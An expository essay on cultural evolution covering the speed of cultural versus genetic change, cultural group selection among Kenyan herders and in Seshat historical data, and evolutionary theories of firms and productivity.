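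Dairying did not have this effect everywhere. *Precision nutrition across climates* points out that herders in Central Asia consume a lot of dairy but have mostly not evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, describes the similar case of the Mongolian steppe as an open puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that making yogurt or cheese removes much of the sugar in milk, so being able to digest that sugar gave herders less of an advantage.

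Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, trace much of recent human genetic evolution to cultural practices such as farming and medicine. But in *Not by selection alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues observe that many people think the evidence for gene-culture coevolution consists of a few key examples, including the case above. They attribute this impression to confusion over what the term should cover.

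### Measuring the speed of culture

Farmers in two Iowa communities switched to hybrid maize in 15 years, while the gene variant that lets adults digest milk took thousands of years to spread. But it is easy to find comparisons that suggest the opposite. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, whereas biologists can see the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change from year to year.

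Perreault therefore compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals. The artefacts included arrowheads, clay pipes, pots and houses, and each rate described a change in some simple dimension, such as length or thickness. The unit was the darwin:

rate in darwins = (ln x<sub>2</sub> − ln x<sub>1</sub>) / Δt

Here x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the average measurements at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. If the walls of a region's pots thicken from 6.0 to 6.6 millimetres in a century, the rate is 0.0953/0.0001, or 953 darwins.

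On a simple average, the artefacts changed faster, at 4,709 darwins against 3,187 for the animals. This comparison is misleading because rates look higher when measured over short intervals. A beak that grows in some years and shrinks in others may change a lot from one year to the next but hardly at all over a century. Perreault found the same pattern in artefacts. He fitted a separate line relating rate to interval for each group and compared the groups over equal intervals.

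Over about a month, artefacts and animals change at the same rate. Over one year, the typical rate is 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals, so an artefact's dimensions change by about 2.2% and an animal's by about 1.5%. Over 1,000 years, the rates are about 349 and 61 darwins, or changes of 42% and 6%. Artefacts therefore change one and a half times as fast as animals over one year and nearly six times as fast over 1,000 years. Perreault also recalculated the rates per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils, and culture was still faster over every interval.

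These results are good evidence of how fast the sizes of durable artifacts change, but much weaker evidence of how fast marriage rules or religious beliefs do. They also cast some doubt on the common impression of accelerating cultural change. Archaeologists usually have to measure older periods over longer intervals, so recent change would look faster even if the actual pace had stayed the same.

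In 2020 a team including Ben Lambert and the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi published what looks like a contrary result. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that songs, novels, cars and medical papers changed about as fast as many animal populations. The team studied 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*, with each collection covering about half a century. They tracked scores of traits, including loud guitars in the songs, wheelbase in the cars and the theme of grief in the novels, and compared the results with long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail.

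Leroi's explanation is that people like things to be new, but not very new. When there has been little guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh again, and musicians return to it until listeners tire of it. Music therefore changes a lot from year to year but not much over 50 years.

Perreault replied, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that the animals in the study produce a new generation about once a year. Humans take 20 years or more. If a moth and a pop song change equally fast per year, a species that changes as much per generation as the moth but has 20-year generations will change only one-twentieth as fast as the song. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural objects evolve faster than human biology. He defended the comparison with moths by arguing that songs have generations too, since a hit takes about a year to inspire others.

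The two studies are therefore compatible. Biologists studied these animals because they hoped to observe evolution as it happened, so the animals are among the fastest-evolving known, and culture that changes at a similar rate is changing fast. Lambert's team also had no data on computers or mobile phones, which Leroi expects would have changed much faster than any animal. For a long-lived species like ours, the evidence suggests that culture changes faster than genes, although some parts of culture, like the basic sound of pop music, change quite slowly.

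### Is culture taking over from genes?

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine propose that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. They published a fuller version in *BioScience* in 2025. In the university's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says, "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast."

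Their argument begins with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how far a herd will improve. In a preprint of the 2025 paper, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, write it as a rate:

ΔZ = h²S / G

ΔZ is the change in a trait's average per unit of time. S, the selection differential, is how much the individuals who reproduce, or whom others copy, differ from the population's average. h², the heritability, is the fraction of that difference that passes to offspring or learners. G is the generation time, which for culture is the time between learning something and passing it on.

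An example with invented numbers shows how culture can change faster than genes. Suppose that in a village of divers, people with better lungs have slightly more children, so that parents can hold their breath 2 seconds longer than the village average. With a heritability of 0.4 and generations of 25 years, the average rises by 0.4 × 2/25, or 0.032 seconds a year. Now suppose that young divers learn technique from the best divers, who can hold their breath 10 seconds longer than the average. The learners pick up only 0.3 of the difference, but they start to teach others after 5 years, so the average rises by 0.3 × 10/5, or 0.6 seconds a year.

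Learning is nearly 19 times faster in this example, even though people inherit technique less faithfully than lungs. Stronger selection and shorter generations each make it five times faster, and poorer copying reduces the combined effect by a quarter. Waring and Wood think that real cases are often like this. Human genetic generations last two or three decades, while cultural ones can last from seconds to decades. Learners can also choose a few excellent teachers, and teachers can correct learners' mistakes.

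The equation measures how fast a trait changes, but whether the change helps anyone depends on whom people copy. If the young divers admire someone for his boat, S may favour his bad breathing technique, and the village will get worse at diving as quickly as it could have improved. Waring and Wood argue that culture has the greater "adaptive capacity", but the equation supports only part of that claim. The equation also leaves out guided variation, which may make culture change even faster.

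In Waring and Wood's account, genes first gave our ancestors the ability to learn from one another, and then genes and culture changed together, as they did with milk drinking. Now culture often solves problems before genetic evolution can respond, a process they call cultural pre-emption. Glasses correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. Caesareans also slightly relax selection against difficult births, so a daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. Waring and Wood see this as a ratchet, since each solution makes people more dependent on hospitals and the societies that run them. They also cite falling fertility as perhaps the strongest evidence of pre-emption, although it has several competing explanations.

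To make the theory testable, they propose two indices:

T<sub>P</sub> = η<sub>C</sub>² / (η<sub>C</sub>² + η<sub>G</sub>²)

T<sub>ω</sub> = σ²<sub>group</sub> / σ²<sub>total</sub>

The first index, T<sub>P</sub>, is culture's share of the variation in a trait that culture and genes together explain. If culture accounts for 30% of the differences between people and genes account for 20%, T<sub>P</sub> is 30/50, or 0.6. The second, T<sub>ω</sub>, is the share of the variation in reproductive success that comes from differences between groups. If the total variance in people's number of surviving children is 2.5, and differences between their groups account for 0.5 of it, T<sub>ω</sub> is 0.2. Waring and Wood expect both indices to start near 0 and to approach 1 as culture comes to matter more than genes, and groups more than individuals.

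A weakness of both indices is that they measure what makes people differ rather than what people depend on. If only half of a town's short-sighted people own glasses, culture explains much of the difference in how well people there see. Once everyone who needs glasses has them, culture explains almost none of it, although the town relies on glasses more than ever. T<sub>P</sub> could therefore fall while dependence on culture rises. The same is true of genes, which are needed for legs to develop but explain very little of the variation in how many legs people have.

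No series of measurements yet shows either index rising, either. Waring and Wood concede that it may be impossible to separate the contributions of genes and culture to a trait such as cooperativeness. According to the preprint, genes still play "an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits", and the transition is far from complete. Their claim that the transition is accelerating is hard to assess without measurements over time, especially since Perreault's work shows how easily recent change can look faster than it was. There is good evidence that culture changes faster than genes, but it doesn't follow that culture is replacing them.

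### The leash and the group

In an older view, genes limit how far culture can change. Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". Genes build the minds that learn culture, and if a practice reduced its followers' reproduction too much, selection would favour people who were less inclined to adopt it.

Waring and Wood found some evidence that genes constrain culture. Languages tend to acquire colour words in much the same order, with black and white first, then red, then yellow or green, probably because of how human vision works. Stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, so archaeologists suspect that early humans lacked the genetic capacity for more culture. But tools eventually became more complex at an increasing pace, and Waring and Wood conclude that the constraint has weakened over time and that culture now leads genetic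 change.

Culture's speed counts against part of Lumsden and Wilson's argument. A harmful practice can spread within decades, while selection for people who resist it might take as long as the milk variant did. Until then, the genetic leash would barely restrain the practice. But genes can influence culture without changing, because the tastes and learning habits they have already produced affect what people copy. Cooking oil spreads quickly through villages because people like fat, a taste that evolved long before anyone sold oil. In the copying rule, part of B comes from earlier genetic evolution. Culture can therefore change faster than genes and still tend to follow inclinations that evolved earlier.

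Another objection is that people move between groups too much for the groups to evolve as units. Biologists use the term "evolutionary transition" for events such as the origin of animals, when single cells combined into bodies and stopped reproducing independently. Waring and Wood think something similar is happening to people, because hospitals, schools and armies belong to groups rather than individuals. Eörs Szathmáry, one of the two biologists who first proposed the theory of such transitions, doubts that it applies because he considers human group structure "too transitory to allow for a major transition in evolution", at least in a purely biological sense. Unlike the cells of a body, which stay together for life, people migrate, marry into other groups and change sides. The biologist Stephen Stearns similarly argues that migration keeps groups too alike genetically for selection to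 act strongly on them, and that trade ties them together.

Waring and Wood reply that this is true of genes but not of culture. Newcomers can adopt the language and laws of the place they move to, so groups can remain culturally distinct while their genes mix. Conformity helps by giving newcomers a reason to abandon their old habits. This reply addresses the point about migration better than Szathmáry's objection. Someone may belong to a nation, a church, a profession and a company at once, with different rules in each, and T<sub>ω</sub> will depend on which of these counts as the group. Waring and Wood say that membership need not be exclusive or permanent, as long as groups determine who survives and reproduces. Their theory therefore holds only if competition between groups is strong enough to shape the rules people live by.

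## Does competition between groups select their norms?

The Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. These raids cause half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area, according to Handley and Mathew's *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020). Communities share the captured cattle, so a man who stays behind can eat just as well without risking his life. He should live longer than the raiders, have more children, and give others more years to learn from him. The norm that men ought to fight should therefore decline, even though a people without fighters might soon lose its herds. The same puzzle arises for any norm that harms the person who follows it but helps the group.

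Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were brave and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. Waring and Wood's theory depends on the modern version of this idea, cultural group selection, which concerns learned norms rather than inborn character. On this account, norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups imitate them.

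### How a group's norms can spread

One way competition can select norms is through one group defeating and absorbing another. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes how a group that loses a war may cease to exist while its survivors join the winners through marriage, migration or force. Their genes mix into the larger group, but their old norms may disappear. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath, quoted in *Prosociality in large human groups more* (Bownds, 2009), argue that selection on culture can therefore be powerful "precisely when genetic selection at the group level is weakest".

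Groups can also spread their norms by growing faster. Rice farmers in Bali who share irrigation water belong to associations called subaks. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* suggests that subaks whose members planted at the same time had larger harvests and so supported more children. When a village became crowded, some of its people settled downstream and probably took its rules and rituals with them. Genetic evidence is consistent with this settlement pattern, but the link between better rules and more children is an assumption.

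Imitation can be much quicker, since nobody has to die or move, but it works best for things that outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with lobster fishers, who belong to "gangs" that defend territories. If one gang's boats have radio antennas, its neighbours can notice and copy them. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it can spread only if gangs without it tend to fail or gangs with it tend to multiply.

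### Gains between groups, losses within them

For example, two fishing villages of 100 people each might have a norm of rowing out to rescue anyone caught in a storm, which 64 people follow in the first village and 36 in the second. Without rescues, everyone would have 1.0 learners. Following the norm reduces a rescuer's learners by 0.05, because some rescuers drown. The rescues add 0.64 learners for each person in the first village and 0.36 in the second, whether or not that person is a rescuer.

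Rescuers in the first village therefore have 1.59 learners each, and the others have 1.64. In the second village the figures are 1.31 and 1.36. The norm's share falls in both villages, from 64% to 63.3% in the first and from 36% to 35.1% in the second. But the first village has grown to about 161 people and the second to only 134, so the norm's share across both villages has risen from 50% to 50.5%. If the rescues had brought half as much benefit, it would have fallen to 49.8%.

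Price's equation can separate the two effects. If learners copy faithfully, it becomes:

Δp = Cov(W<sub>g</sub>, p<sub>g</sub>) + E[Cov<sub>g</sub>(W, x)]

Δp is the change in the norm's share of the whole population. Success, as before, means the number of learners relative to the population's average. The first term on the right, selection between groups, is the covariance between the norm's share of a group, p<sub>g</sub>, and the average success of that group's members, W<sub>g</sub>. It is positive when groups with more followers do better. The second term, selection within groups, is the covariance within each group between a person's success, W, and whether they follow the norm (x is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't), averaged over all groups. It is negative when followers do worse than others in their group. In the two villages, the first term adds 1.26 percentage points and the second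 subtracts 0.78, so the norm's share rises by 0.48 points.

### How different do groups have to be?

Beheim and Bell, in *Why cultural distance can promote*, use the same kind of cost and benefit in a general formula for a person's success:

w = w<sub>0</sub> + bp<sub>g</sub> − cx

Here w<sub>0</sub> is success without the norm, c is how much following it lowers a person's success, and b is how much everyone's success rises if the whole group follows it. Average success is b − c higher in a group where everyone follows the norm than in one where nobody does. The between-group term is therefore proportional to (b − c) times the variation between groups, and the within-group term is proportional to −c times the variation within them.

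Let F be the share of all variation that lies between groups. F is 0 if every group has the same mix of followers and others, and 1 if each group is uniform but groups differ. The norm then spreads if (b − c)F is greater than c(1 − F), which rearranges to:

(b − c)/c > (1 − F)/F

The left side is the group's net benefit divided by the individual's cost. In the two villages, F is 0.14²/(0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.078, so the net benefit has to be nearly 12 times the cost for the norm to spread. It was 19 times the cost in the example where the norm spread, and 9 times in the example where it declined.

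In 2009 Bell, Richerson and McElreath used this condition to compare culture with genes. They calculated cultural F from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and genetic F from existing measurements of human populations. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* reproduces their conclusion that group selection has much more scope to act on culture. For neighbouring groups, F averaged about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. A cultural norm that disadvantages the individuals who follow it would need a net group benefit of about 12 times their loss, compared with about 200 times for a genetic trait. The two villages would have an F of 0.005 if 53.5% of one and 46.5% of the other followed the norm.

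A ratio of 12 is still hard to reach, and the figure depends on which groups one compares. The survey compared countries, whose schools, laws and broadcasters make their citizens alike. Among ethnic groups within one country, only about 1–2% of the variation in survey answers lies between groups, which raises the required ratio to between 49 and 99. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* mentions a further difficulty, a "cancellation effect". Cooperative groups often have cooperative neighbours, so they compete mostly with rivals that are as hard to beat as they are.

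The example of the two villages also shows that F has to be maintained. The norm is declining in both villages, so once the first has replaced the second, nothing will stop the norm from disappearing.

### When cowards pay a fine

Punishment can prevent this decline. Turkana men beat and fine age mates who show cowardice in a raid, and may refuse to help them later. If the penalty is greater than the risk of fighting, a man is better off joining the raid. The cost c is then zero or negative, and the norm can spread between groups whenever it benefits the group at all.

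Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes older versions of the theory of cultural group selection, in which people copy the majority even to their own disadvantage, from newer ones, in which punishment makes following the norm worthwhile. In the newer versions, groups settle into different sets of rules, each stable because nobody gains by breaking them alone. Competition between groups then determines which sets become common. Boyd, who helped develop both versions, now says the theory predicts that norms will tend to benefit groups, not that people will be altruists.

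Punishing someone for breaking a norm takes effort and risks a fight, so everyone would prefer to leave it to others. One proposed solution is that people also punish those who fail to punish. In theory this can stabilise any norm, including a harmful one, so competition between groups is then needed to explain why useful norms are common. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* objects that real people may not punish non-punishers. It points out that an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson produced substantial cooperation without assuming that they do, and argues that theorists turned to group selection too soon.

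Smith's review of the experiments supports these doubts. When people play games in which they can cooperate or be selfish, they seldom conform to the majority. They tend to copy whoever earns the most, and cooperation often falls as a result, because the highest earners are the most selfish. People do punish selfish players, but experiments designed to distinguish their motives found that they did it to get better treatment in future rather than to uphold a norm for its own sake. The evidence for psychological habits that would keep groups at different norms is therefore weak, though real groups can also enforce norms through fines, elders and courts.

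### Centuries of extinction in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used anthropologists' reports of warfare among farming societies in New Guinea to estimate how fast groups replace one another. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports their estimate that 10% of clans died out every 25 years. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a norm that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region by group replacement.

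A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that only clans without the norm die out, and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The norm's share of clans then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 every 25 years. If 10% of clans have the norm at the start, 90% have it after about 525 years. If 1% have it at the start, reaching 90% takes about 1,075 years. In reality, clans also die out through bad luck or because they are small, which would slow the process further.

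War and absorption could therefore have shaped customs that took many centuries to spread, but not customs that change within a lifetime. Smith notes that some forms of cooperation among foragers have changed within a generation. Imitation and migration could work faster, but he doubts they explain changes that track local conditions so closely.

### Whom do Kenyan herders help?

Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction. If competition between groups selects their norms, people should cooperate most with those whose norms resemble their own, because a norm of helping such people benefits the population in which the norm spread. The researchers asked 759 members of nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements on topics such as family life, punishment and raiding, and used the answers to calculate F. The clans belong to four peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who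 compete for pasture, water and livestock.

Almost all of these people also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing animals. Depending on the participant, the stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan in the same ethnic group, or another ethnic group. For the Turkana, the researchers also varied whether the stranger came from the same territory.

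Cultural F ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territories of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples. At the higher values, a costly norm would need a net benefit of only about 4 to 10 times its cost to spread. By contrast, a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found no genetic F above 0.002.

The prediction held. In the researchers' statistical model, raising F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would approve of cooperating. Distance between the groups made no significant difference once the model included F. But F and distance had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and had a lower correlation with distance, 0.63.

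A bigger limitation is that the study gave everyone who judged a story about another people nearly the same kind of F, an average across peoples. Much of the result must therefore come from herders favouring their own people, which other theories also predict. The study also measured what people call right, not what they do. Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, who say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters.

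Handley and Mathew's better argument is that competition between culturally distinct peoples would explain where cooperation stops. Turkana norms forbid a man to steal from nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, but encourage him to raid the Samburu. Peace with the Samburu would save lives too, and elders sometimes try to negotiate it. If people adopted rules because they benefited from them, it is hard to see why those rules would exclude the Samburu. The Rendille are an exception that suggests negotiation also matters. They are militarily weak, and they approved of helping the powerful Samburu more often than helping other Rendille clans, who are culturally closer to them.

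### Ten thousand years of armies and states

Researchers can use historical records to test whether group competition had large effects over longer periods. Seshat, a databank of past societies, records features such as population, government and weapons in a form suited to statistical comparison. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues used it to trace 46 military technologies through 373 societies in 35 regions, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They tested which conditions in one century predicted the level of military technology in the next.

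Good predictors of advanced weapons included world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the arrival of iron and cavalry. A society's own population, territory and system of government had no detectable effect. This counts against the idea that advanced weapons were merely a by-product of large states.

The team then looked for causes of social complexity, which covers the size of societies and the sophistication of their institutions. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) had reached a compatible result for Africa and Eurasia, where large societies tended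 to arise in places that had farmed for longer and lay closer to the steppe. The steppe matters because mounted nomads threatened the farming societies nearby.

It is less clear that war was the cause. Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains that the 2022 study used military technology as a stand-in for the intensity of conflict. But iron is also used for axes and ploughs, and horses carry goods and messages, so both could have helped states grow in peacetime. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that finding which change came first does not prove that it caused the other. The growth of states also does not show that norms that require personal sacrifice spread, since a ruler can enlarge a state by conquering and taxing people who don't want to belong to it. In *Is war creative*, Turchin describes a public debate in which he argued that warfare turned villages into huge states.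 The opposing view was that warfare was an unfortunate side effect of their growth. The Seshat results make Turchin's view more plausible but do not settle the question.

### A retracted paper about gods

Many researchers have suggested that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies grow, because people who feared such gods could trust strangers. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others published a Seshat study in *Nature* that seemed to refute this, reporting that such gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people.

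Bret Beheim and other researchers then found that 61% of the Seshat entries had no record of whether people believed in a moralising god, and that the analysis had treated all of these gaps as evidence that they did not. Most of the gaps were for smaller societies, so the analysis was almost bound to find that the gods came late. When the critics used only the known cases, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the gods came first. The authors retracted the paper in 2021.

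The retraction does not prove that moralising gods made societies grow. The known cases come disproportionately from literate societies, and people without writing can believe in a punishing god for centuries without leaving a trace. The team's later study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), found that warfare, supported by available resources, contributed to both large societies and moralising religions, and that neither directly caused the other.

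The episode does show that how researchers handle missing data can determine the answer to a question about world history. The study of military technology is less exposed to this error, because evidence of weapons and walls survives better than evidence of beliefs, and because the study did not fill in missing values for the technology it was trying to explain. Still, the field relies heavily on one source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, counted eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. Agreement among those six is weaker evidence than it would be if each team had coded its own data.

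### Is "group selection" just history?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the term "group selection" adds nothing to ordinary history, since everyone already knew that some societies conquer others because they have better weapons or organisation. People usually design these advantages, and a conquering empire succeeds by becoming larger and more powerful, not by producing many copies of itself. He also doubted that war would produce people inclined to sacrifice themselves, since rulers can force or pay others to fight.

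Pinker is right that the equation does not reveal any new force. Smith explains that, at least in simple cases like the two villages, describing a change as selection between groups gives the same answer as describing it as individuals doing well because their group does well. But Pinker's point about design has the same weakness as Gabora's, because selection can act on variants that people invented deliberately.

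A more useful question is whether a norm would have become common without competition between groups. In the 1970s, the Turkish fishing village of Alanya had overfished its waters. After a decade of trial and error, its fishermen agreed on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect, because they wanted to keep fishing. Their agreement didn't depend on the collapse of a rival village. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for her work on many such cases. In a comment on Bell's paper, published by Cognition and Culture, Nicolas Baumard asked why group selection was needed as an additional explanation.

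One answer is that explaining where a rule came from does not explain how far it spread. Ostrom also described water users in California who worked out rules for sharing groundwater without pressure from rival groups. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted the rules, and Smith accepts that this spread could count as cultural group selection. Another is that people cannot always reach a better rule by themselves, even if they can see it. A Turkana man who decided on his own to stop raiding would pay a fine, and his neighbours would keep raiding.

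Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures that found similar moral rules in all of them, including helping kin, returning favours and being brave. If punishment could stabilise any norm and competition between groups was weak, moral rules should vary more. Either people mostly design rules that suit them, or most of the groups with bad rules have already disappeared. The survey fits both explanations, and only records of how rules changed over time could distinguish them.

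### Competition can reward conquest

Group competition favours whatever helps one group gain on another, which may not be good for people in general. Sharing food in a drought may help a group in this way, but so may stealing the neighbours' herds. The Turkana norms combine trust among Turkana strangers with lethal raids on other peoples. The four peoples would lose fewer men if they all stopped raiding, but a people that stopped alone might lose its cattle. A conquering state can also spread its language and laws by force, and those laws then count as successful whether or not the conquered people are better off.

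However, different kinds of competition can favour different norms. Beheim and Bell suggest that where groups have more to gain from trade than from fighting, selection may favour generosity to outsiders and skill in dealing with foreign customs. They also show that a high F does not always help norms that benefit the group. For example, a group may do best with a mixture of risk-takers and cautious people, but a high F would mean that most groups have nearly all one type. Modern firms and states often compete for customers, workers or ideas rather than land, so their competition could favour quite different norms from those favoured by cattle raiding.

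There is also no good evidence that larger and more organised societies are more brutal in war. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no relationship between their size or centralisation and how indiscriminately they killed their enemies. Societies that expanded by conquest did not differ much from the others. A conqueror who spares the defeated gains people to tax and recruit, who may later adopt the conqueror's norms.

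## Do firms, states and laws evolve by selection?

Soltis and his colleagues estimated that one New Guinea clan in ten died out every 25 years. Businesses turn over much faster. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) reports that in the United States more than one job in ten disappears each year as workplaces shrink or close, and more than one in ten is new. About nine-tenths of this reshuffling happens within narrowly defined industries, so competition has plenty of opportunity to favour some ways of running a business over others. An industry can improve because better firms replace worse ones or because existing firms get better, and theories of how organisations evolve disagree about which matters more.

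### Profit as a filter

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets can produce orderly results whatever managers are thinking, because profitable firms survive and those that make losses disappear. Economists commonly assume that firms choose whatever will bring the highest profit. Alchian objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, because every choice has a range of possible results and a manager cannot know in advance whether a safe plan or a risky one will earn more.

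In his example, travellers drive out of Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though no driver planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, without any driver changing route.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already use less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry as a whole will end up using less labour per machine, a change researchers would miss if they relied only on interviews.

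Survival is poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the first winner's lead is gone. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

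Alchian thought that real managers copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as customary mark-ups, rather than acting at random. Some copy badly and stumble on something better. He regarded imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. His argument does not support Milton Friedman's later, stronger conclusion that economists can treat surviving firms as if they maximised profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so the market selects among practices that firms have tried, which may all be far from the best possible.

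### Routines that grow with the firm

If selection is to have lasting effects, something about a successful firm has to persist. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), this is the firm's routines, which include its production techniques and its habits of investing and doing research. Routines play the part of genes, except that a firm can change its own. As Kwasnicki explains in *Evolutionary models’ comparative analysis*, their best-developed model follows firms that all make the same product. Each round has five steps:

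1. Each firm produces as much as its capital and its technique allow.
2. Total output determines a single market price, which is lower when there is more to sell.
3. Each firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs, including what it spends on research.
4. Research gives the firm a chance of discovering a new technique and a chance of copying a rival's. The firm then uses whichever is best of these and its current one.
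5. Profitable firms invest and grow, sometimes with bank loans. Firms that lose money shrink, and they leave the industry if they become too small.

To see how the steps interact in a simplified case, suppose customers spend 220 on the product each round and two firms start with 100 units of capital each. The first firm makes 1.2 items per unit of capital, the second makes 1.0, and each unit of capital costs 1.05 to run. Together they make 220 items, so the price is 1. The first firm earns 0.15 per unit of capital and the second loses 0.05. If their capital grows or shrinks by these amounts, they start the next round with 115 and 95 units. They then make 233 items, the price falls to 0.94, and the second firm's loss roughly doubles to 0.11 per unit of capital, although its technique is no worse.

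Average output per unit of capital has risen from 1.10 to 1.11 without either firm improving. But if the second firm had copied the first firm's technique, the average would have risen to 1.20. Imitation can therefore improve an industry much faster than the growth of good firms and the decline of bad ones.

Nelson and Winter also fitted a version of the model to American data from the first half of the twentieth century. It reproduced the broad pattern of growth, in which output per worker, wages and capital per worker all rose. This is only weak support for the theory, because conventional models in which firms choose optimally produce the same pattern. Winter acknowledged in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the approach had more influence on fields such as strategic management and organisation theory than on economics.

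### Firms too rigid to adapt

In Murat Yildizoglu's later version of the model, which Kwasnicki also describes, some firms learned from experience how much to spend on research, and these firms generally came to dominate the industry. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought selection among real organisations has nearly the opposite effect. They argued in 1977 that organisations seldom change fast enough to keep up with their surroundings, because they have already paid for specialised equipment, their departments defend their budgets, and precedent and law restrict what they can do. Populations of organisations therefore change mainly because people start new ones and old ones fail.

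In 1984 they added that selection itself makes organisations rigid. Customers, lenders and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires an organisation to work in much the same way from day to day, which makes it harder to reform. Changing its mission, technology or authority structure disrupts the routines that made it reliable, so it may fail during the change even if the new arrangement would have suited it better.

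Hannan and Freeman claimed that organisations do change, but usually more slowly than their environment. If they were right, much of the improvement in an industry should come from new firms replacing old ones.

### Do firms improve, or do better firms replace them?

Economists have tested this by splitting the growth of an industry's productivity into parts. They start from the average

P = Σ s<sub>e</sub>p<sub>e</sub>

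where p<sub>e</sub> is the productivity of workplace e and s<sub>e</sub> is its share of the industry. P can rise because workplaces become more productive, because the more productive ones gain share, or because good workplaces open and bad ones close. Price's equation makes a similar split between selection and alteration.

The split between improvement within firms and reallocation between them depends partly on the method. Suppose two boatyards each employ half the workers in an industry and produce 10 boats per worker over a decade. In the next decade, one yard produces 12 boats per worker and its share of the workers rises to 60%, so the industry average rises from 10 to 11.2. Improvement within the yards accounts for 83% of this increase when calculated with the original shares, all of it with the final shares, and 92% with the average of the two. Foster and colleagues warn that estimates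 of reallocation's contribution are sensitive to such choices and also vary between industries and periods.

*Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) attributes about three-quarters of the rise in the productivity of Chinese state-owned firms' capital, and 61% of the rise in the productivity of their labour, to improvement within surviving firms. The entry of firms into the state-owned group contributed 28% of the rise for capital and 26% for labour. The closure of overstaffed firms contributed 11% for labour, but exit made no positive contribution for capital.

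In British manufacturing in the 1980s and early 1990s, virtually all productivity growth among single-factory firms came from efficient factories opening and inefficient ones closing. Among firms with several factories, openings and closures accounted for about half. But a firm that closes its worst factory and opens a better one is adapting, even though this appears in the figures as one factory replacing another.

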